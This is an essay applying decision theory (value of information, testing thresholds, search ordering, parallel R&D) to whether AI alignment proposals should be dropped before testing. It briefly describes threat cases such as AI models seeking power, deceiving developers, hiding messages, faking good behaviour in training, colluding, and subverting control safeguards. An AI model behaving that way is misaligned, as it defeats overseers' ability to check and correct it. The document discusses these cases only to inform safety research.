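# Dropping alignment proposals before testing them: the value of information and the risk of abandoning a workable idea

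## What is being decided when an alignment proposal is dropped?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. The problem grows as models become more capable, because they can do more harm when they pursue the wrong aim and because their overseers find it harder to check work they could not have done themselves. An alignment proposal is a specific idea for dealing with this problem. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping it will learn the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes.

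Researchers have thought of more alignment proposals than they have the people, computing power and money to pursue, so some have to be dropped. Some are dropped because of an argument alone, before anyone has run an experiment. Whoever makes that choice doesn't know whether the proposal would have worked, much as a drug company doesn't know which compounds will work when it chooses which to take into trials. They may drop a proposal that would have worked or spend resources on one that won't.

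### The present portfolio

A portfolio is the set of proposals, or of broader research directions, that a group, a funder or a whole field keeps working on. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, gives a good public picture of the whole field's portfolio. It covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts some 800 links into about 70 "research agendas". An agenda is a research direction rather than a single proposal. It is a loose body of work across several papers and organisations, with similar methods or aims, or just the same circle of collaborators. Debate alone has variants, such as the "prover-estimator" protocol of Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, so the number of individual ideas that somebody might drop is well above 70. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year.

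The reviewers also guessed how many people work on each direction, in full-time equivalents. The largest is "iterative alignment", which means nudging a model towards better behaviour by training on its outputs. They estimate that more than 500 people work on it, mostly in the teams that finish and polish models at the large AI companies. Most other directions are much smaller, as a selection from Arb Research shows.

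| Research direction | What its researchers try to do | General approach | Target case | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained model | Cognitive | Worst | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret | Engineering, cognitive | Average | 50–100 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a trained model | Cognitive, engineering | Pessimistic | 10–50 |
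| Control | Get useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert safeguards | Engineering, behavioural | Worst | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supervise strong models with weaker ones | Engineering | Average | 2–20 |

The last row comes from the *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website. The right-hand column does not add up to a headcount, because the same people can appear under several directions.

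The two label columns follow a scheme by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. "General approach" describes the kind of work. Engineering means adjusting a system and observing the results, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, cognitive work studies the algorithms in between, and work in maths and philosophy supplies concepts for the other three. "Target case" describes how hard alignment is in the world the work is meant for. In the average case, which the reviewers call optimistic in their notes on method, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and dangerous capabilities are harder to reach than alignment. In the worst case, models seek power, deceive their developers without practice, and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case lies between the two.

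All of this is rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of it. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), the researcher behind one entry corrected its target case from "worst-case" to "pessimistic" and its staff from "1–10" to two. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), someone from AE Studio, the company behind one small direction, pointed out that three of its papers were listed under invented titles, though the links were right. The staff figures are good enough to tell a direction with a hundred people from one with ten, and the labels are the reviewers' best guesses about other people's work.

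### Four outcomes, and three ways of dropping

A proposal is workable if, once fully developed, it would do its job on the systems its designers have in mind. A group deciding whether to keep or drop a proposal can make two kinds of mistake. Dropping a workable proposal is a *false negative*, and keeping an unworkable one is a *false positive*. The terms come from medical testing, and here "positive" means that the group kept the proposal.

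Whether a proposal is workable depends on the systems its designers have in mind. The reviewers label weak-to-strong generalization an average-case proposal. Suppose a critic shows that a strong model already bent on deception would exploit the weak supervisor's mistakes. The argument may be sound and the proposal still workable, because its supporters offered it for a world where alignment is less difficult. The critic and the supporters then disagree about how much difficulty to prepare for, and more detail about the training method won't settle that. A group that drops the proposal because of this argument is betting that alignment is harder than the supporters assume. If the group is wrong, its decision is a false negative.

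"Dropped" is also too coarse a word, because abandoning a proposal can mean different things. A group may reject it for good, having concluded that no version of it deserves more work. The group may shelve it and name a condition for coming back. Debate, for example, could wait until models can sustain a long technical argument. Or the proposal may go without money or staff, without anyone reaching a verdict on it. *Pruning* covers the deliberate acts, rejection and shelving.

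In the short run, all of these look the same from outside because no work gets done. They differ in how a mistaken decision gets corrected. A shelved proposal comes back if somebody remembers to check the condition. A rejected proposal comes back only if somebody reopens a closed question, usually against the people who closed it. An unfunded proposal needs only a willing researcher and a grant, but its supporters have no stated objection to answer and may never learn what held it back.

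It is not always clear which kind of decision a group has made. Among the year's outputs, Arb Research lists an update by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. The team reported negative results on practical tasks and said that it was "deprioritising" research on the tool. That is weaker than rejection, and the word alone does not specify the conditions under which the team would resume the work. The team made the decision after running experiments, so this is not an example of dropping an untested idea. It was also only one team's decision, and the survey still estimates that 50 to 100 people work on sparse coding and lists 44 outputs for the year. If one group drops a proposal while others keep working on it, a mistaken decision is much easier to correct.

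Simple neglect is harder to spot. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many research directions might help with each of 13 core difficulties listed by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). Twenty-nine bear on the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 on a superintelligence's ability to fool human supervisors, and 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values. None is counted for the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to verify. The count doesn't show whether researchers considered ideas for that problem and rejected them all or, as seems at least as likely, nobody took one up.

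In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), Gavin complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", and observed that its live agendas had changed completely in five years. Later editions of the survey keep a "graveyard" of directions known to be inactive, but inactivity does not show whether anyone judged the idea to be bad.

### What a filter does

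Any way of sorting proposals is a filter, whether it is an argument, a small experiment or a grant committee's taste. A filter's effect on a batch of proposals depends on which proposals are in the batch and how the filter sorts them.

The *prior probability* is the chance that a proposal is workable, judged before the filter is applied. For a large batch, this is roughly the share of proposals that are workable. Two rates describe the filter: the share of workable proposals it passes and the share of unworkable proposals it passes. A perfect filter would pass every workable proposal and no unworkable ones, and a coin toss would pass half of each.

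Suppose researchers come up with 200 proposals, 10 of which are workable, and a critic passes 80% of the workable ones and 10% of the rest.

| | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Workable (10) | 8 | 2 false negatives |
| Unworkable (190) | 19 false positives | 171 |

The critic has cut 200 proposals to 27, and a much larger share of those 27 would work than of the original batch. This is useful, but most of the 27 are still unworkable, and the critic has discarded a fifth of the proposals that would have worked.

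Of the 173 proposals the critic dropped, 171 were unworkable, so the critic was right about 99% of the time. Someone who dropped proposals at random from the same batch would be right about 95% of the time, because workable proposals are rare in it. A high success rate among rejections is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, and a critic can achieve one while dropping most of the workable proposals. Assessing false negatives requires knowing the share of *workable* proposals that survive, which can't be determined from the success rate among rejections alone.

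A critic can't fix the problem just by being stricter or more lenient. A stricter critic passes fewer unworkable proposals but usually rejects more workable ones, and a more lenient critic does the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better information about the proposals, which a test is supposed to provide.

### Why the errors are hard to count

Nobody knows the real figures for that table. Filling it in would require learning which proposals were workable, and there is much more evidence about that for one column than for the other.

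When a group keeps a proposal, people build it, run it and publish what happened. If it is unworkable, there is a fair chance that others will see it fail, though the failure may come late, since a method can do well on current models and break down on more capable ones. A dropped proposal leaves no code or results, and often not even a written description. A bank has the same problem with loans. It learns which borrowers default, but never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

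When a workable proposal is wrongly dropped, the mistake usually comes to light only if somebody keeps working on it and succeeds. These cases are a poor sample because they overrepresent ideas with stubborn advocates. Without an advocate, a proposal stays dropped even if it would have worked. In principle, a funder could test a random sample of rejected proposals to get an unbiased estimate of how often workable ones are rejected, but this would require some of the work that the rejections were supposed to save.

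Surveys of the field also miss ideas that were dropped in conversation. Arb Research tries to include early and hard-to-explain work, but concedes that it mostly captures ideas that someone could already write a paper about.

The imbalance probably affects how people choose. A funder who backs a failure has to explain it, but when a funder turns away a proposal that would have worked, usually nobody finds out. Reviewers therefore learn to be cautious about false positives but learn very little about false negatives, so even a careful one may come to reject too much without noticing. This does not show that alignment researchers do reject too much. They may be right to be strict if workable proposals are rare enough and tests expensive enough, but they cannot establish that by pointing to the absence of visible mistakes.

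### The dispute

Some researchers think argument can responsibly rule out most proposals early. Theorists such as Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who ask how a proposal would fail before anyone builds it, broadly belong to this group. On this view, many proposals share the same few flaws, and those flaws may not appear in any experiment on current models, so testing every idea would be slow and falsely reassuring.

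Others think that only experiments can separate workable proposals from unworkable ones, because arguments about systems that nobody has built so easily go wrong. Some research directions come close to putting this into practice. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes AE Studio's programme, in which about 15 people look for good but overlooked empirical ideas and build prototypes of them. The same review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers researchers who have given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and take their feedback from "proxy tasks", smaller problems that stand in for the ones they care about. The weakness of the experimental side is that results on a proxy task can mislead too.

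The first side's argument relies on criticism letting most workable proposals through, and the second side's relies on small experiments stopping most unworkable ones. Neither claim is obvious. The answer also depends on the resources a test requires, which have fallen for some experiments now that AI agents can run them.

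## When is a test worth its cost?

Testing an alignment proposal takes money, computing power and researchers' time, and produces only information. That information is valuable only if it could change what a group does next. If the group would drop the proposal regardless of the result, or develop it regardless, the test is a waste for this decision, even if the result is interesting.

Decision theorists calculate how well the group would do on average if it chose now, and how well it would do if it saw the test result first. The difference is the *value of information*. A test is worth running if this value exceeds the test's cost.

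The group has to judge whether a test is worth running before it knows the result. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) find the best action for each possible result, then average the expected values of those actions, weighted by how likely each result is.

### A worked example

Suppose a group is considering a proposal with the following features.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
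|---|---|---|
| Value of a workable proposal | V | 100 |
| Cost of developing a proposal fully | D | 10 |
| Prior probability that the proposal is workable | p | 5% |
| Cost of the test | c | 2 |
| Share of workable proposals that pass the test | b | 80% |
| Share of unworkable proposals that pass the test | a | 10% |

The amounts could be in millions of dollars or months of research time, as long as they all use the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, who might measure both the gain from a better drug and the loss from a longer trial in patients cured.

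Without a test, the group can develop the proposal or drop it. Developing it costs 10 and has a 5% chance of bringing in 100, so it yields 5 − 10 = −5 on average. Dropping it yields 0, so that is the better choice.

Now suppose the group runs the test first. The prior and the pass rates are the same as for the imaginary critic who cut 200 proposals to 27, so the chance of a pass is 27 in 200, or 13.5%. Eight of those 27 proposals were workable, so a pass raises the probability that the proposal is workable from 5% to about 30%. Development then yields about 29.6 − 10 = 19.6 on average, and the group should go ahead. If the proposal fails, the probability falls to about 1.2%. Development would then lose nearly 9 on average, so the group should drop the proposal, as it would have done without the test.

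Averaging over the two results gives the value of the decision with the test:

0.8 × 0.05 × 100 − 0.135 × 10 = 4 − 1.35 = 2.65

The best choice without the test is worth 0, so the information is worth 2.65. The test costs 2, so running it leaves the group 0.65 better off.

A proposal can therefore be worth testing even when it isn't worth developing. Here the test will probably change nothing, since the group will drop the proposal 86.5% of the time. The test is still worth its cost because a success is worth ten times the development cost of 10, and the group spends that 10 only on the few proposals that pass.

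### The most a test could be worth

A perfect test would pass every workable proposal and no others. The group would develop the proposal 5% of the time and gain 90 each time, so the information would be worth 4.5, which is the most that any test of this proposal can be worth.

In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard explains this limit with a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. The highest fee worth paying is the most that any experiment on that quantity could be worth. A group can easily calculate this value without knowing how accurate real tests are, and if the cheapest experiment costs more, none is worth running.

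The imperfect test in the example is worth 2.65 out of a possible 4.5. Of the missing 1.85, 0.9 comes from workable proposals that fail the test (a 1% chance of losing a net gain of 90) and 0.95 from unworkable proposals that pass (a 9.5% chance of wasting 10). Eliminating both kinds of error would gain 1.85 on average, so by an argument of Raiffa and Schlaifer's, the group should spend at most an extra 1.85 on a more accurate test.

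The value of a test depends on how much its result can improve a decision, as well as on how much uncertainty it resolves. In Howard's main example, a company is bidding for a contract and knows neither what the work will cost nor how low its rivals will bid. It thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an average profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add 1/96 to that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide, because the company could bid just below its rivals whenever the contract looked profitable and stay out otherwise.

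Learning both quantities would add 29/96, slightly more than the two gains combined. Something similar can happen with an alignment proposal that rests on two doubtful assumptions. If confirming one would still leave the proposal's chance of working too low to justify developing it, testing that assumption alone is worth nothing, but testing both could be worth a lot.

### The testing threshold

The same reasoning shows how promising a proposal has to be before anyone should test it. Suppose a group tests a proposal and develops it only if it passes. On average, this yields

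bpV − [bp + a(1 − p)]D − c

Here bpV is the value of the workable proposals that pass. The expression in square brackets is the overall chance of a pass, so multiplying it by D gives the average spending on development. Dropping the proposal untested yields 0, so testing is the better choice whenever the whole expression is above 0. Solving for p gives the *testing threshold*, the lowest probability of being workable at which a proposal is worth testing:

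p* = (c + aD) / (bV − (b − a)D)

In the example, this is (2 + 1) / (80 − 7) = 3/73, or about 4.1%, just below the proposal's prior of 5%. A group that couldn't run tests should develop a proposal only if its prior exceeded D/V, which is 10%. For priors between 4.1% and 10%, the right decision depends on whether a test is available.

The 3 in the numerator is 2 for the test plus 1 for developing unworkable proposals that pass the test. A cheaper test would reduce only the 2.

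The prior also has an upper limit, which is 7/27, or about 26%, with these numbers. Above it, the group should develop the proposal without testing it, because the test's fee and the loss from wrongly rejecting workable proposals would outweigh the savings from avoiding wasted development. The test is most valuable at a prior of 10%, where the information is worth 6.3 and the group would otherwise be indifferent between developing the proposal and dropping it. The information is worth less on either side of 10% because a result is less likely to change the group's decision.

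The threshold moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Testing threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| A workable proposal is worth 1,000 | 0.4% |
| A workable proposal is worth 50 | 9.1% |
| Development costs 20 | 6.1% |
| The test passes only 60% of workable proposals | 5.5% |
| The test passes 20% of unworkable proposals | 5.4% |
| The test is perfect | 2.2% |

Four of these six changes would make the 5% proposal not worth testing. Nobody can estimate an untried alignment idea's chance of working to within a percentage point or two, and estimates of the available experiments' pass rates are hardly better, so the formula is of little use in close cases. It is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two people who both give a proposal a 2% chance could still disagree about testing it because one values success at 100 and the other at 1,000, and more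 argument about the proposal's flaws wouldn't settle that.

Raiffa and Schlaifer did not expect anyone to run such calculations on every option. In their view, a decision maker first chooses by intuition which options deserve attention, and should use formal analysis only where it seems likely to be worthwhile. They add that informal judgement will sometimes quite properly leave only one option. So the value of information does not support testing every proposal, or even calculating whether each one is worth testing.

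### What the formula leaves out

The formula rests on several assumptions. One is that values add up across proposals, so two workable proposals are worth 200. This overstates their value if they overlap, because the second would add less than the first. Another is that the group spends D on every proposal that passes. In practice, a group might notice halfway through development that a proposal was failing and save the rest of the money, which would lower the threshold. A third is that the group cares only about averages. A group that could not afford a run of failed tests would have reason to be more cautious.

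The most questionable assumption, at least for alignment, is that an unworkable proposal costs nothing beyond its development. A developer who trusts an unworkable safety method may release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose that each unworkable proposal that the group develops causes additional harm H. Then D + H replaces D wherever the formula counts the cost of an unworkable proposal, and the threshold becomes

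p* = (c + a(D + H)) / (b(V − D) + a(D + H))

If H is only 7, the threshold rises just above 5%, and the test in the example is no longer worth running. If H is 100, as large as the benefit of a workable proposal, the threshold is almost 16%. In that case, a proposal with a 5% chance of working should be dropped even if it passes the test, because a 30% chance of gaining 90 doesn't make up for a 70% chance of losing 110.

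This gives advocates of theoretical criticism a better argument than the cost of experiments. If a misleading pass can do serious damage, weak tests of unlikely proposals are worth little, even if they are cheap. But the argument depends on the group acting on the pass. If a pass leads only to a stricter test, and nobody relies on the proposal until it has passed that one too, most of the expected harm disappears.

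### Which proposal to test first

So far we have considered each proposal separately, but proposals often compete. If two training methods do the same job, a developer will use only the better one, and finding a second adds nothing once the first is good enough. The developer therefore has to decide which proposal to test first and when to stop looking.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem and opens with an example about research. An organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and is considering two technologies, alpha and omega. It can investigate both but will use only one. Investigating alpha costs 15 and will reveal savings of either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Investigating omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of revealing savings of 240, and otherwise reveals none. The organisation should investigate omega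 first, even though alpha is cheaper to investigate, has a higher average saving and a better worst case, and in Weitzman's version also gives an answer sooner.

Starting with omega is better because, if it succeeds, the organisation has its 240 and never has to pay for alpha. If omega fails, alpha is still available. Neither of alpha's possible results would be good enough to end the search. In *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) find that, without interest or delays, starting with omega yields 78 on average. Starting with alpha would yield 75. With Weitzman's delays and an interest rate of 10% per period, the gap narrows to 56.3 against 55.9.

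In the general problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains a prize X, and the searcher knows the odds of each possible prize but not which one is inside. Opening a box costs c. The searcher can open any number of boxes, one at a time, and keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value*, z. Imagine that the searcher already has a prize worth z. Opening another box helps only if it contains something better, and the gain is then X − z. The reservation value is the z at which the average gain exactly covers the cost of opening the box:

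c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the possible prizes. The searcher should open the boxes in order of their reservation values, from the highest to the lowest, and stop as soon as the best prize found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every unopened box. Omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70 when there is no discounting.

This result is convenient because a box's reservation value depends only on that box. A funder with 50 proposals could score each one separately and sort the list, without comparing every possible sequence.

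If a box contains either a prize V, with probability p, or nothing, the equation simplifies to c = p(V − z), so

z = V − c/p

The term c/p is the average amount a searcher would spend on tests for each success if there were an endless supply of such boxes.

For example, two rival proposals might each have a conclusive test that costs 2, with prizes measured net of development costs. One is a long shot with a 5% chance of being worth 100, so its reservation value is 100 − 2/0.05 = 60. The safer proposal has a 50% chance of being worth 50, so its reservation value is 50 − 2/0.5 = 46. The group should test the long shot first because its reservation value is higher, even though its average prize is 5, compared with 25 for the safer proposal.

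Writing out both plans confirms this. If the group starts with the long shot, it pays 2 and has a 5% chance of finding 100 and stopping. Otherwise it pays another 2 for a 50% chance of 50. The total is

−2 + 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−2 + 25) = 24.85

If the group starts with the safer proposal and finds 50, it should still test the long shot, because 50 is less than 60. That second test brings the average up to 50.5. If the safer proposal fails, testing the long shot is worth 3. The total is

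−2 + 0.5 × 50.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 24.75

Testing the proposals in the right order gains only 0.10, and choosing the wrong order loses little in both examples. Leaving out the long shot loses more. A group that tested only the safer proposal would average 23, so including the long shot adds 1.85. This is probably the more important lesson for a funder who tends to back the proposals with the highest average value.

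### Why uncertainty makes a test more valuable

Long shots do well under Weitzman's rule because a searcher can throw away a bad result. The reservation value depends on the good outcomes, and it doesn't matter whether a disappointing prize is slightly disappointing or worthless, since the searcher will take something else either way. Spreading the prizes out without changing their average makes the best ones better, which raises the reservation value.

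Each of the proposals below has an average prize of 25 and costs 2 to test.

| Chance of success | Prize | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 23 |
| 50% | 50 | 46 |
| 25% | 100 | 92 |
| 5% | 500 | 460 |

Someone who cared only about averages and had to adopt one of these proposals without testing it would have no reason to prefer one over another. If the group can test them, it should start from the bottom of the table.

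This argument supports testing unlikely proposals that would be worth more if they worked, not unlikely proposals in general. When V is the same for every proposal, as when they would all solve the same problem equally well, it drops out of the comparison, and the group should start with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A proposal with a 5% chance of success should then wait until the group has tried one with a 50% chance, unless the less likely proposal costs no more than a tenth as much to test. Supporters of a neglected proposal therefore need to show that it would achieve something its more plausible rivals wouldn't, such as remaining reliable on much more capable systems.

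The rule also assumes that the group can keep testing proposals until it is satisfied. If it can run only one test, it should choose the safer proposal, which yields 23 on its own, over the long shot, which yields 3. Weitzman notes that alpha likewise beats omega when the organisation can investigate only one of them, and that a deadline similarly favours less risky options. A researcher who expects very capable AI systems within a couple of years may therefore have good reason to pass over a long shot that would be worth testing first in a longer search.

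### Where the ranking fails

Weitzman's rule requires the boxes to be independent, and alignment proposals often aren't. Several may rely on the same assumption, for instance that people can judge arguments about work they could not have done themselves. Testing one proposal then changes the estimated odds that the others will work. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should give some priority to boxes that provide information about others, but saw no simple way to build this into the rule. A proposal just below the testing threshold could be worth testing solely for what the result would show about other proposals.

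Later work suggests that the difficulty is fundamental. Beyhaghi and Cai describe results by Chawla and colleagues showing that when prizes are arbitrarily correlated and searchers must learn the pattern from samples, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best preset order would earn. The problem is probably milder for funders, who do not face arbitrary correlations and may know quite well which proposals share an assumption. But a list sorted by separate scores will still undervalue experiments whose results bear on many proposals.

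The rule can still be useful when tests are inconclusive. In Weitzman's model, opening a box reveals exactly what it contains, whereas the test in the running example is sometimes wrong. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues found that a version of the rule still works if inspection happens in stages and the searcher must complete every stage before claiming the prize. The searcher recalculates a box's reservation value after each stage and always works on the box with the highest value.

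The running example fits this pattern if full development settles whether the proposal works. Before the small test, the proposal's reservation value is about 16. Passing raises it to about 66, and failing lowers it far below zero, so the group needs to update its ranking of proposals after every result. Suppose a rival proposal has a reservation value of 40. The group should work on the rival first, but if the rival disappoints and the original proposal then passes its test, the original should move ahead of any other proposal with a reservation value below 66.

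The rule fails when the searcher can take a box without opening it. This is often possible with alignment methods, since a company could use a new training method in its next model without testing it first. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies the problem through the example of a student choosing between two schools. The student can enrol in either school without visiting it, and each visit reduces the student's payoff by 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability.

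If the student had to visit a school before enrolling, Weitzman's rule would apply, and the student should visit A first because its reservation value is 4 and B's is 2.5. When the student can enrol without visiting, visiting B first is better. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student can enrol at A without visiting it, because even the worst version of A is worth more than 0. Visiting B first yields 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.56 for visiting A first.

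Doval then adds a school C, which the student should visit before the other two. The student should visit B next if C turns out to be worth 0, but A next if it is worth 1.5, so no ranking drawn up in advance can be right in every case.

The loss from using a simple plan anyway is limited. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, consider plans that fix in advance which boxes the searcher will never open, which must be opened before being taken, and the order for opening them. They prove that the best such plan always achieves at least 63% of the highest possible average, and at least 80% when there are two boxes. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Guha and colleagues had already proved the 80% figure for any number of boxes, in work that most researchers in the area had overlooked.

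The option to adopt a proposal without testing it hardly matters for the unlikely proposals that groups are most tempted to drop. In the running example, adopting the 5% proposal untested loses 5 on average, so the option is worth nothing as long as the group can adopt nothing instead. The option matters for proposals that already look good enough to adopt, where a group may do better to test the alternatives.

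## What is lost when a workable proposal is dropped?

The testing formula gave a workable proposal the same value, 100 in the running example, whatever else the group was working on. In practice, dropping a workable proposal usually costs less than its full value. The group loses nothing if another of its proposals would have done the same job, or if somebody picks the idea up again before anyone needs it. On average, the loss is

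L = V × s × r

The loss from dropping a workable proposal is V × s × r, where V is the proposal's full value, s is the chance that none of the proposals the group keeps would do the same job, and r is the chance that nobody revives the idea in time. If V is 100, s is 60% and r is 70%, the loss is 42.

This is the loss if the proposal was workable. If that is still unknown, the expected loss is this amount multiplied by p, the probability that the proposal is workable. The formula also assumes that one workable proposal is enough, that a revived proposal is as good as one that was never dropped, and that an unworkable proposal has no value.

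### Backup from other proposals

Suppose a group keeps ten proposals, each with an independent 5% chance of being workable. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so there is a 40.1% chance that at least one works. With nine proposals, that chance is 37.0%. Dropping one proposal therefore lowers the chance of having a workable one by about 3 percentage points. The reduction is less than 5 points because, even if the dropped proposal would have worked, there is a 37.0% chance that at least one of the other nine works too.

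Dropping five of the ten proposals loses 17.5 points, more than five times the loss from dropping one. The loss rises from 3.2 points for the first cut to 3.9 for the fifth because each cut leaves less backup for the next. A reviewer who judges each rejection as if all the other proposals were being kept will underestimate the total loss. Several funders could make the same mistake if each drops a different proposal and assumes the others are keeping theirs.

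### Shared assumptions

Now suppose that all ten proposals rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each proposal has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, and if it is false, none of them works. Each proposal still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 40.1% to 32.6%. Adding more proposals that rely on this assumption could never raise that chance above 50%.

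Dropping one of these ten proposals lowers the chance that at least one works by only 1.9 percentage points. If the dropped proposal would have worked, the assumption must be true, and then each of the other nine has a 10% chance of working instead of 5%. Similar proposals are therefore good backups for each other when their shared assumption is true, but they all fail when it is false.

Suppose instead that the group has nine of these proposals and is considering a tenth that doesn't need the assumption. The tenth also has a 5% chance of working, but adding it is worth about 3.5 points.

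| Proposal dropped | What the group keeps | Points lost | Loss if the proposal was workable (V = 100, no revival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten independent proposals | Nine independent proposals | 3.2 | 63 |
| One of ten that share an assumption | Nine that share the assumption | 1.9 | 39 |
| One that doesn't need the assumption | Nine that share the assumption | 3.5 | 69 |

Dropping the dissimilar proposal loses more than dropping any of the others, although it is no more likely to work. It would be worth as much as a tenth proposal of the similar kind even if its chance of working were only 2.8%.

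The testing threshold also rises when other proposals could serve as backups. Suppose the group must decide whether to test a proposal before it learns how the other nine turn out. It should then replace V with 63 if the proposals are independent, which raises the threshold from 4.1% to 6.9%, or with 39 if they share an assumption, which raises it to 12.5%. A proposal with a 5% chance of working would be worth testing on its own, but not in either of these cases. It may become worth testing again if the others fail, which is a reason to shelve it rather than reject it.

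*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same problem for safety methods that a developer uses together. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, and the other nine methods add no protection beyond the first.

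Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see how much the methods' weaknesses overlap. Three of the methods train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system or, in weak-to-strong generalization, from a weaker supervisor. The same five conditions could make all three fail. These include models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce.

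Debate and representation engineering have far fewer weaknesses in common. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Early deception threatens this method but not debate, where an opponent could expose it. Of the two, only debate is vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Only poor generalisation from alignment training clearly threatens both.

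A group that already works on the three feedback methods would probably lose more by dropping debate than by dropping one of those three, if all four were equally likely to work. Dung and Mai go further and argue that researchers should often prefer a dissimilar method to one that is less likely to fail. They used argument to judge which conditions threaten which methods, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their analysis gives a reason to ask about overlap, but it is weak evidence of how much any two methods overlap.

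### Nelson's case for parallel work

The classic argument for pursuing several approaches at once comes from the economist Richard Nelson, who studied Air Force research at the RAND Corporation. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he found the case clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third depends on the cost of experiments.

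Nelson's best-known example, from a 1961 paper, concerns a new fighter aircraft. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives the figures. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and finishes a good one if it has one.

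| Prototypes built at once | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

A second prototype saves money as well as time. It costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. A third makes the project slightly more expensive but is still worthwhile if a month's delay costs $1 million.

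Scherer objects that Nelson never considered building the prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds at most three and stops as soon as it finds a good design, the average cost falls to $80.4 million, lower than for any of the parallel plans, but the average time rises to 65.7 months. On these figures, that plan beats all the parallel ones if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000, so the case for parallel work depends on delay being expensive.

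In a later model of Scherer's, each trial has only a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in 25 times the cost of a trial every year. If all the trials must run in the first year, the best number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of at least one success. If they can be spread over two years, the best plan allows for up to 174 trials, with an 83% chance of success, and is substantially more profitable. Spreading them over three or four years adds little. A group in this position should plan for more approaches than it starts at once. The approaches left for the second year would look idle during the first, but the group would need them if the first batch failed.

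In Nelson's example, even a poor design eventually becomes a working aircraft, so the extra prototypes only save time and money. In alignment, every proposal in a portfolio may fail. This strengthens the case for trying many proposals, since Scherer found that the best number of parallel approaches rises as success becomes more valuable and each approach less likely to succeed. However, alignment proposals are less independent than Scherer's trials, which weakens the case. He warns that an organisation that favours one broad technical approach will get less out of the same number of trials.

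A group could avoid all this if it could predict which proposal would succeed. In *Some Features of Research by Economists on Technological Change*, Nelson (2012) looked back on a conference of economists from around the time of his fighter paper. He recalled that inventors often had great confidence in their own ideas, but that it was very difficult to predict who would succeed.

### Revival and deadlines

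Dropping an approach loses less if another approach succeeds or if the dropped one is revived later. The atomic bomb project is an example of both. In 1942, American officials were backing five ways of producing the material for a bomb. According to Scherer, centrifuges had been one of the two best prospects in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and officials cancelled the plant in November 1942. The project lost little because two other methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of low-income countries, but that revival would have come too late for the war if the other methods had failed.

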